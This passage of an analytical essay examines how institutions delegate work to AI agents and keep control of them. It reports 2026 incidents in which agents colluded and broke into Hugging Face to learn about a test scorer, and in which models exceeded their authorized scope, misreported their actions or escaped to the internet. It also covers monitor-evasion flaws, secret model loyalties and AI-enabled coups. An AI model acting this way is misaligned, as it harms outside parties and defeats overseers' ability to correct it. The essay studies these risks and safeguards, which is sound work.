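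Records of everyday use show the same weakness. Anthropic's *Economic Research* finds that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's own researchers use AI agents. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Many of these long tasks were therefore joint work, even when the agent did most of it.

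### Wider permissions

Permissions are harder to measure than task length, but the amount of work labs give to agents is a rough guide. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, that ratio had been below one. The median researcher now uses more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth each use more than $7,000.

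eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. It does show how thin supervision can get. If the researchers did nothing all day except watch their agents, they would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work.

Claude writes about 80% of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. People still review code before it goes into use, and review has become the slowest step, much as one would expect from Gwern's argument about Amdahl's law.

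Outside the labs, the consulting firm McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The agents may be doing minor work, or the savings may take longer to appear. The survey gives little sign that agents run the parts of these companies that make the most money.

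Firms do hand over whole tasks. In an earlier study of how people use Claude, nearly eight in ten business interactions were automated, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*. Coding made up 44% of the traffic from customers who had built Claude into their own software. This is a lot of delegated work, but a company that automates its invoices has not handed over the choice of what business to be in. Luna, the AI shop manager, had much wider permissions, but people had still set its goal.

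Institutions can also withdraw permissions. After the July incident, OpenAI restricted what its agents could access during training, and in August it moved work on its most capable model to more secure systems.

### Who chooses the work

Anthropic has published the most direct estimate of how far AI has moved from doing research to running it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude, under human supervision, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic notes that its own models made these ratings. The pro-AI bias that Trabelsi and colleagues found is a reason to have people rate a sample of the same work.

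Leading a project is also different from choosing it. A doctor can lead a flu trial that the health agency's director decided to run. The 26% figure is compatible with two situations. If Claude runs a quarter of Anthropic's projects and people pick all of them, Anthropic has handed over a lot of management but very little direction. If Claude proposes the projects and busy researchers approve them, Anthropic has handed over real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense.

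AI has also improved at the smaller choices within a project. Anthropic compared the next step a researcher took with one a model proposed. The best model's proposal was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to gentic.news. Anthropic thinks people are still better at choosing which problems matter and noticing when an approach is a dead end. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that in June the company described three possible futures and placed itself in the one where AI makes work far more efficient while people keep control of the direction of the work.

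OpenAI describes a similar division of labor. On 6 September it said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For now, people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to release a system.

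OpenAI supports this with a breakdown of the text its agents produce, of which high-level planning is still a tiny fraction. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent could have a large influence on plans without writing much planning text. A suggestion as short as "drop the second project" could change a plan, while a program can run to thousands of lines. A better measure would be how often researchers changed their plans because of an agent's proposal.

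### Given a question, can AI choose how to answer it?

A person can also set the question and let the AI decide how to pursue it, a middle level between assigning it a task and letting it choose the priorities. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with the research questions of two papers submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet public. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own model use, and a separate budget for experiments. It had full control of a computer and could use the open web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work.

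The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the researchers whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In one, the agent had tried a few signals for detecting a change in a model's data, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed.

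The agents' judgement failed at particular moments. Their first ideas were close to the ones the human authors had started with, but they dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small tests that couldn't have been conclusive. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but chose a method after 5. AI reviewers found many of the faults that human graders later did, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, almost all the same failures recurred.

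Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which could do better. They don't know how much of the progress at leading labs depends on this kind of open-ended research. If most of it comes from raising scores on well-defined measures, which agents already do well, a lab could automate much of its work before its AI learned to judge a research direction.

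### Do bounded assignments keep behaviour bounded?

An organization that decides what its tools work on still relies on them to stay within their assigned tasks. Suppose the health agency's protocol-writing system needs a figure that is missing from its trial records. Given the same required output, deadline and budget, a restrained system would report the gap and stop, while one that optimizes only for finishing by Friday might search a hospital's private files for the figure.

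In July, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises. Each agent had to use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, but some of the exercises were accidentally impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied what followed on behalf of METR, with help from the research nonprofit Redwood Research, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained private records and code.

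By then, the agents already had a way to produce the answers. They kept going because they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers. Hundreds of agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, largely to learn how to get past this check, which OpenAI did not have as far as the investigators could tell. Many noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their assignment, but this very rarely stopped them. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out.

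The same month, OpenAI described milder cases in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It had told a model built for very long tasks to share the results of an exercise only on the company's internal chat. The exercise's instructions asked for results on a public website, and the model followed those instead, despite restrictions meant to prevent it. Earlier models had given up on posting the results publicly. In another case, a model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. OpenAI suspended internal access to the model, then restored it with closer monitoring.

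OpenAI traced part of the trouble to its models getting worse at remembering instructions as a task went on, and training them to remember helped. It also noticed that each step in a long task can look acceptable even when the steps together produce a result nobody would have approved. A manager who approves each step separately may therefore not have limited the result at all.

Forgetting can't explain everything, though. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity work before its release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model carried out an attack outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. The institute ran these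 tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation.

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model tended to go beyond what users had authorized without checking with them, and in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. The inaccurate reporting may matter more to an institution directing the model than the overstepping, because leaders can't correct a breach they don't know about.

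GPT-6.1 Astra had also become better at finishing difficult tasks, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* suggests that the two changes are connected. Developers want an agent to push through obstacles, and a limit on its permissions is also an obstacle. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the balance was hard to find. This somewhat supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that training AI to be effective makes it more driven, although here the drive was to finish a task that a user had assigned.

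### Long-term goals, or a short task without restraint?

An AI could break into a company because it has a hidden plan for the next decade or because it will do anything to pass this week's test. The written reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face offers some evidence about which motive they had. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons.

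| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Broader access to shared systems or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

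The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully, but the two most common reasons both concern the test. In a separate summary, Greenblatt (2026) says that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The agents researched ways to alter the records of their own work, which Christiano had worried about in 2022, but their aim was to mislead an automatic scorer. Some also accepted an early end to their own runs so that others could learn from the result, which an agent protecting a long-term plan of its own would have had a strong reason to refuse.

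Training gives another reason to favour the short-term explanation. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in June that developers might use reinforcement learning on tasks lasting a week or a month at most. He expected such a system, by default, to learn to get a high score by the end of that period, which is very different from wanting to take over the world. He thought deception learned on short tasks could plausibly spread to long ones, but he didn't expect this by default. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Shah had also looked into earlier reports of models lying and scheming and found most didn't closely resemble the behaviour people fear.

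Shah made his prediction before the July attack, and it depends on training tasks staying short. OpenAI's post describes models that may act for days or even weeks, but it doesn't state how long their training tasks last. If developers train models on longer tasks, then by Shah's reasoning the models would have longer-term goals.

Some of the agents' behavior in July is hard to explain by their individual scores. The agent that set up the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. Others shared discoveries that couldn't help them, and the investigators saw no sign of agents free-riding on the others' work. An agent that passes on its research before it stops is acting toward a goal that extends past the end of its own task, if only by hours or days.

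For a few days, the agents together came closer to having a lasting goal than any one of them did. They shared an aim and beliefs about the scorer, and coordinators divided up the work. This roughly meets List's conditions for a group agent, though nobody had organized the agents into one. They had parallel jobs and faced the same scorer, unlike the rival planners and critics in Drexler's open agency, so a trick that worked for one could work for all of them. An institution that hands out thousands of similar bounded tasks creates the same common interest among the agents doing them.

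Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, takes a much darker view than the short-term explanation suggests. She was one of the investigators, and had expected to find that a few agents had stolen an answer key. Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, she writes, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She accepts that the agents weren't pursuing a long-term goal. But she fears that another jump of this size, in scale, cooperation and the horizon of their goals, could lead agents to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and she thinks they will probably be capable of that within six months. One reader of her essay suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating and hiding information helped it do so.

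The reader's explanation better fits the evidence about the agents' goals. But it is less comforting than it sounds, because Bostrom's argument about resources applies even to short-term goals. An agent whose goal is only days away can still have a use for another company's passwords. Two thirds of the agents in the table aimed to get broader access to systems or credentials for a test that would be over within days.

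Persistence also seems to vary between models. Most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model that the company calls highly persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%, though that share also depends on how many copies of each model were running. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, agents stopped with time and money left over and wrote up a weak result. Those agents had an open question and no score they could be sure of, while the July agents had a definite target and, in many cases, no legitimate way to reach it.

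Nobody knows whether the July agents would have submitted their answers and finished after passing their test, because many of them, including the main coordinators, stopped abruptly early on 12 July, apparently because something outside shut them down. METR wants future investigators to find out whether agents would have been willing to do worse, and whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The right fix depends on the cause. OpenAI plans to keep the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. If that training rewards the model whenever nobody detects a breach, it could teach the concealment that Christiano described.

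## Who ensures that the directing institution pursues acceptable goals?

Suppose OpenAI's new training works, and its next model does only what its users have authorized. The health agency's leaders could trust it to do a task and stop on Friday, but leaders who wanted to track their political opponents could trust it just as much. An obedient tool helps its directors pursue whatever goal they choose, so someone has to check that the goal is acceptable and have the power to change it.

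*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an essay on an online forum, argues that the first AI systems with human-like general abilities will probably be obedient, because the people in charge of AI projects like power and prefer their own values to an average of everyone's. It also seems easier to train an AI to follow instructions than to give it good values, and an obedient AI leaves room to correct mistakes. The essay is speculative, but most of the designs from Drexler onwards also leave the goal to whoever gives the AI its work.

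### The chain from the public to the tool

Voters direct a health agency indirectly. They elect a legislature, which passes a law and a budget. The agency turns these into a plan, and a contractor may run the AI tools that carry it out. In a company, the law and the shareholders constrain a board, which appoints executives, who direct the tools. At each step, one party acts for another that can't watch everything it does, which economists call a *principal–agent problem*.

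| Link | What passes down it | How it can give way |
|---|---|---|
| Public to legislature | One vote every few years, on every issue at once | Voters can't reward a single policy, and they rarely notice a disaster that didn't happen |
| Legislature to agency | "Prepare the country for a pandemic" | The law is so vague that almost any plan satisfies it |
| Agency to contractor | A target of 50 million doses in storage | The contractor reaches the number with doses that are about to expire |
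| Contractor to tool | "Cut the cost per dose" | The tool drops the spare supplier that the country would need in an emergency |
| Public to company board | Laws, customers' choices and the share price | People who bear the harm may be neither customers nor shareholders |
| Board to executives | A mission statement | The executives control most of what the board hears |

Legislators often have to keep a mandate vague to pass a law at all, since those who disagree about vaccines and hospital beds can still agree on "preparedness". In an agency with 2,000 staff, doctors, lawyers and accountants fill in the details according to the standards of their professions. If AI tools replace most of these staff, the few people who write the valuation fill in the details instead, and the legislature may never learn what they chose.

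Better tools can also widen the gap between what an institution measures and what it wants to achieve. A purchasing officer with a target of 50 million doses might still reject a batch that will expire soon, because she knows what the doses are for, but a tool that optimizes only the count would accept it.

A few people can capture an agency because they have more at stake than anyone else. Suppose a vaccine maker gains £300 million from an overpriced contract, at the expense of 60 million taxpayers. Each taxpayer loses £5, which isn't worth an afternoon of anyone's time, while the company can afford a large team of lobbyists. The agency's officials will then hear from the company every week and almost never from the taxpayers.

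Formal oversight of a company can also fail. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its formal authority over the company to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Whether or not the board was right, it couldn't enforce its decision. The employees had a large influence on the outcome because OpenAI couldn't run without them. They would lose that influence if AI did their work.

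Rivalry can weaken every check on directing institutions at once, because each rival has a reason to postpone the checks until it is ahead. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a hypothetical, extreme case in which many governments and companies each control an AI that can improve itself. Any of them could order its AI to hide, grow stronger and attack, and whoever does this first probably wins. The least scrupulous leader has the advantage, because a decent one hesitates to risk mass destruction.

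One reader objected that if striking first works so well, a decent group could also strike first, to stop anyone else from building such an AI. The author replied that this might succeed but would probably be bloody, so decent people would put it off. In the essay, the author accepts that a handful of governments might keep the peace for a while, as the nuclear powers have.

### Can an institution keep a long-term goal?

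A ten-year health plan has to survive at least two elections if no parliament lasts longer than five years, and voters may not reward a government that keeps to it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that US voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. The paper estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

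A government could fail to keep its plan even without elections. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that this can happen to a government that never changes its aims and always does what is best for its people. This problem, now known as *time inconsistency*, is that the best plan today may not be the best one to follow when the time comes.

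Patents were one of their examples, and a vaccine contract works in a similar way. Suppose the agency promises a company £800 million for a vaccine that is worth £2 billion to the country. The company must spend £500 million on research and then £100 million on production. If both sides keep the bargain, the country gains £1.2 billion and the company gains £200 million. But once the company has paid for the research, it would accept any price above £100 million rather than abandon the vaccine, so a government that considers only its immediate choice offers £150 million. The company foresees this and never starts, so neither side gains anything.

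This limits Bellman's method of planning one step at a time, which works when the world responds only to what the planner has done. Companies and voters also respond to what they expect the planner to do next. An AI tool that recalculated the best plan every year would always recommend the lower offer, unless its valuation included the damage to the government's reputation.

Kydland and Prescott also applied the argument to inflation. A government promises stable prices, but once firms and workers have agreed on wages, it can briefly create jobs by letting prices rise. Workers come to expect this and ask for higher wages in advance, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs.

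Many countries have made their central banks independent. In the United Kingdom, the government has set the inflation target since 1997, while the Bank of England chooses the interest rate to meet it. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the bank's governor has to explain why in a public letter.

This arrangement separates choosing a goal from pursuing it, as a directing institution does when it sets goals for its tools. The economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers reported in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation. But countries that especially dislike inflation may also be the ones that make their central banks independent, so independence may not explain all of the difference.

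It would be harder to do the same for pandemic readiness, which has no reliable measure comparable to the monthly inflation figure. A health board whose members serve fixed ten-year terms could protect a readiness plan from a minister who wants the money before an election, but it would also protect a bad plan from voters with good reasons to reject it.

### A seizure of power that needs few people

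Even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, any of whom can refuse. In August 1991, a group of Soviet officials tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev, but elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempt collapsed within three days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove this check, because a leader with enough capable AI would need far fewer people.

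Davidson and colleagues warn of coups carried out with AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

AI could add to the danger that an institution will pursue unacceptable goals. A leader could replace people with AI that openly obeys one person. For instance, a president might insist that military drones put his commands above court orders. Strikes would also lose much of their force if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

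An AI could also have a secret loyalty. The head of an AI company could order its AI workforce to build a hidden allegiance into the next model, which would then help build it into later models. The government might buy one of those models for its army without knowing about the allegiance. Finally, a company far ahead of its rivals could give a few people exclusive access to the equivalent of a huge staff of strategists and hackers.

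Limiting AI tools to bounded tasks doesn't prevent an institution from using them to pursue unacceptable goals. One tool can write drone software, another can plan troop movements and a third can draft an emergency decree, and each task has a defined endpoint.

There are good reasons to doubt that a coup would be easy. An army would first have to hand over its weapons to AI, and officers have strong reasons to be careful about that. Davidson and colleagues accept this but think competition between countries could rush them. Plotters would also have a much smaller advantage if courts, opposition parties and rival companies had similarly capable AI. The warning depends on reasoning and the history of ordinary coups, since nobody has yet attempted one with AI of this kind.

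In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that a person who attempted a coup with AI would also make it much easier for a misaligned AI to seize power. The plotter would have to trust the AI with the takeover and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. If that is right, people worried about AI-enabled coups and those worried about AI takeovers should want many of the same safeguards.

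### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a danger that could arise without anyone plotting it. Institutions serve people partly because they need those people. A government needs soldiers, officials and taxes on wages, so it has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend.

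Suppose 60% of a country's tax revenue comes from wages. A month-long general strike would be an emergency for the government. If AI did most of the work and wages brought in only 5%, with the rest coming from AI companies, ministers could wait for the strikers to give up. Workers would still have the right to strike, but using it would put little pressure on the government.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that such losses reinforce one another. Companies that no longer depend on human workers can use their wealth to change the law, and a state that no longer depends on its taxpayers has less reason to stop them. People could lose their influence permanently through small steps, without a hostile AI or any single dramatic advance. Preventing this would take international coordination, regulation and much new research.

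For now, governments have a reason to provide for some people whose labour they don't need. They pay pensions, for example, because pensioners vote. But voting works because officials count the votes honestly and soldiers accept the result. If AI tools replace those officials and soldiers, the power of a vote will depend on the rules the tools follow and on who can change those rules.

Many governments that live off oil pay little attention to their citizens, but Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them for decades. Good institutions may therefore last even when a government needs its citizens less. Norway still needs its workers, though, so we can't tell from its case whether such institutions would last if it didn't.

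Another objection, made in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that accounts like those of Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. But people who are losing influence still have some, and could use it to slow AI down. AI companies interrupted their own work several times in 2026, although the public didn't make those decisions.

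### A promise dropped and a limit kept

In 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. On 24 February 2026, it adopted a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy without that pledge. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

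This looks like time inconsistency, because the pledge demanded little in 2023 but keeping it in 2026 might have meant falling behind competitors. Anthropic can reasonably argue that a careful company achieves little by stopping while careless ones continue. But any company can call itself careful, and outsiders would most want the pledge to apply when the race is close.

Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals and revises it. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the old version of each goal that the company has completed or substantially changed. One goal, set in February, was to build a system that finds ways around Anthropic's safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme. Anthropic reported in October that it had met this goal, ahead of the January 2027 deadline. The archive shows what the company promised and when it changed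 its goals, but Anthropic itself sets and changes the goals and reports whether it has met them.

Anthropic kept a different limit when the US defence department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, three days after the new policy took effect, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which required military contractors to cut their ties with it. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) notes that the government had historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries.

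The department didn't stop using Claude immediately. When a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the designation in March, the military was still using the model in its bombing campaign in Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had punished the company for criticizing it. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, one of her reasons was that Hegseth had proposed forcing Anthropic to supply its technology, as though it were essential to the country, days before he declared the company a risk. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

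On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result, by two votes to one, in a separate case under another law. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority relied partly on limits that Anthropic trained into Claude. Because these had stopped the model from doing tasks that government users requested, the majority held that the department could reasonably worry that a defence system might fail when the military needed it. The dissenting judge thought Congress meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for a US company that openly builds safety limits into its products.

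The second ruling allows the department to keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that companies could otherwise be punished for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November.

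Both sides can claim to defend the chain of delegation. Voters elect a president, not the head of an AI company, so the department has some reason to object to a supplier deciding how the military may act. But citizens also need protection from their own government, and a limit on mass surveillance provides some. The same Anthropic executives who kept this limit had just removed another one, and the public had no say in either decision, which is awkward for the company's supporters.

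### Pauses that the companies chose

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models that the company intended to release. The pause followed the Hugging Face attack and early signs that the Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to check its models' behaviour and its safeguards.

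In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its systems and fixed the weaknesses they found.

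According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired every flaw affecting the safeguards it was using, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks over the summer after disclosing that its models had taken unauthorized actions. Most of the training had restarted by the start of September, but some environments stayed closed for manual review or better monitoring, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company moved about 150 product engineers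 to security, reliability and privacy teams.

Anthropic went further on 30 November, pausing the general release of new advanced models and delaying early training of its next model from November to January, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained AI to research future ones. Anthropic had listed on the stock market 11 days earlier, so it now also has to justify such delays to public shareholders.

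These pauses are evidence that companies will sometimes voluntarily give up speed for safety. But OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's summer pause followed incidents or warning signs, most lasted only weeks, and the companies decided when it was safe to restart. A company that was falling behind its competitors might decide differently.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls a general halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He thinks a leading company can pull its rivals toward safer practices, for example when job applicants turn those rivals down and tell them they preferred Anthropic's safety work. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence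 so that it can lead on safety, and that this causes others to race too. He considers even Anthropic's safety practices far from adequate.

Both companies now ask for rules that would also bind their rivals. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI says that its September pause hurt its competitive position and that shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind. Kydland and Prescott's argument applies here, because a company that expects to be tempted later has a reason to want a rule it can't drop by itself.

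### Dividing authority and publishing the rules

One remedy, modeled on central banks, is to separate the people who set a goal from those who pursue it. A legislature could set the health agency's goal and forbid certain uses of AI, the agency could choose the tasks, and a third body could control the rules that the agency's AI tools follow. A director who wanted to track her opponents would then need help from people she hadn't appointed.

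Davidson and colleagues would also share access to the most capable AI among several independent institutions, so that no small group has it alone. Ferreira and Li's model of company boards gives another reason to share access, since a better-informed director is harder to supervise unless her supervisors also have good tools. But sharing access slows decisions, and in a fast-moving epidemic, three bodies that each take a week to agree may do more harm than one that occasionally makes a mistake. The agency could allow quick action on tasks it can reverse, such as moving masks between hospitals, and require wider agreement for those it can't.

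Developers can also publish the rules they want their models to follow, as OpenAI does in its *Model Spec* and Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude. Anthropic's 2026 version instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Users and journalists can compare a model's behaviour with the published text and ask why the developer removed a sentence.

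Publishing a model's rules doesn't prove that the developer trained the model on them, and a model with a secret loyalty could follow them in every test. The rules also need to cover models that the developer uses internally, because its executives could otherwise keep an unrestricted version for themselves.

### A tool that refuses unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws even when the people directing them order otherwise. The paper focuses particularly on AI that does government work. An official who orders an unlawful arrest today needs people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse. An "AI henchman", which is loyal to the official and ignores the law, would carry out the order. The paper also proposes giving AI agents legal duties without giving them legal rights.

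Courts can still punish the official afterwards, but this is weak protection against a leader who controls the prosecutors. An AI that declines the order prevents the harm.

A tool that refuses its director follows a standard that the director didn't choose, which seems to conflict with the idea of a tool without aims of its own. The conflict is small if the standard only rules actions out, because the AI can satisfy it by stopping and doesn't need money or influence to do so. But developers who reward refusals may instead produce an AI that tries to prevent the harm, as in Carlsmith's example of the bomb, and money and influence would be useful to that AI.

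The AI will also make mistakes about the law. Suppose the health agency gives its tools 10,000 orders a year, of which 10 are unlawful. If the tools refuse 90% of the unlawful orders and 1% of the lawful ones, they correctly refuse 9 orders and wrongly refuse about 100. More than nine in ten refusals are then mistakes, and frustrated staff will want to switch the refusals off. Military law deals with a similar problem by expecting soldiers to refuse clearly unlawful orders, not every order they doubt. The agency's tools could do the same, and send doubtful cases to a lawyer who doesn't answer to the director.

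A tool that performs only bounded tasks may see too little to recognise an unlawful plan. A director who wants to track her opponents can ask one tool to match names with phone numbers, another to map where the phones have been, and a third to list the people who attended a rally. Each request could come from an ordinary outbreak investigation. A tool that knew the purpose of every task would catch more abuse, but it would also know most of the agency's long-term plan. It is safer to have a separate system read all the orders, with the power to stop a task and call in a person but not to start tasks.

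People also disagree about who should be able to change the standard. In the discussion of *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, one participant wanted developers to give AI an artificial conscience modelled on a good and wise person's. Another objected that people don't agree on which values are correct and can't foresee all the side effects, so any such plan has to be reversible. The first participant hoped that the AI would at least let people shut it down, even if they couldn't change its values. An AI can openly refuse an order and still meet that condition, as long as it doesn't lie, sabotage the work or resist being switched off.

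The law is a better standard than a developer's private values in one respect, because a legislature can amend it after public debate. But a ruler who controls the legislature can make almost anything lawful, and an AI that follows the law would then help him. Law-following AI also would not have settled Anthropic's dispute with the defence department, because the department had asked only for lawful uses.

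The appeals court's ruling also shows how easily a government can get around a supplier's voluntary limits. If it can treat those limits as a security risk, it can exclude that supplier and buy a model that refuses less from someone else. A law that required every supplier's AI to refuse unlawful orders would prevent this, as long as the director couldn't retrain the model on her own. Retraining should require the consent of someone she can't dismiss.

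## How do separation of duties, approval gates and audit trails work when AI does the tasks?

If a director needs someone else's consent to retrain a tool, she can't change its rules in secret. Banks, armies and accountants relied on this kind of control long before AI. *Separation of duties* divides an important process so that no single person or system can complete it alone. An *approval gate* stops work until an authorized person or body permits the next step. An *audit trail* is a protected record of who or what took each action, when, and on whose authority.

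People designed these controls for human workers, who are slow, make different mistakes from one another and can explain themselves to an inquiry. AI tools can work faster than anyone can read, and copies of one model can do several jobs at once.

### Two keys

A safe-deposit box often has two locks. The customer keeps one key and the bank keeps the other, so one careless or dishonest person can't open the box alone. Nuclear forces use a *two-person rule*, under which a weapon fires only if two people both give the correct command. Computer scientists have called this idea *separation of privilege* since the 1970s. A related principle, *least privilege*, gives each person and program only the access its job requires, so that a mistake does less damage.

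The computer scientist David Clark and the accountant David Wilson described a version for business in 1987. They argued that armies mainly want computers to keep secrets, while companies mainly want to stop people from falsifying the accounts. In their model, people can change important records only through approved programs that keep the records consistent, much as double-entry bookkeeping enters each payment in two accounts. One clerk orders the goods, another records the delivery, and a third pays the invoice only if it matches the order and the delivery record. The person who certifies a program can't also use it, and every change goes into a log that people can add to but not rewrite.

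People can change roles under separation of duties. Nash and Poland, in a reply to Clark and Wilson, describe a product for protecting financial transactions that uses a *dynamic* form of the rule. Under a dynamic rule, an official might request one payment and approve another, but she can't approve her own request.

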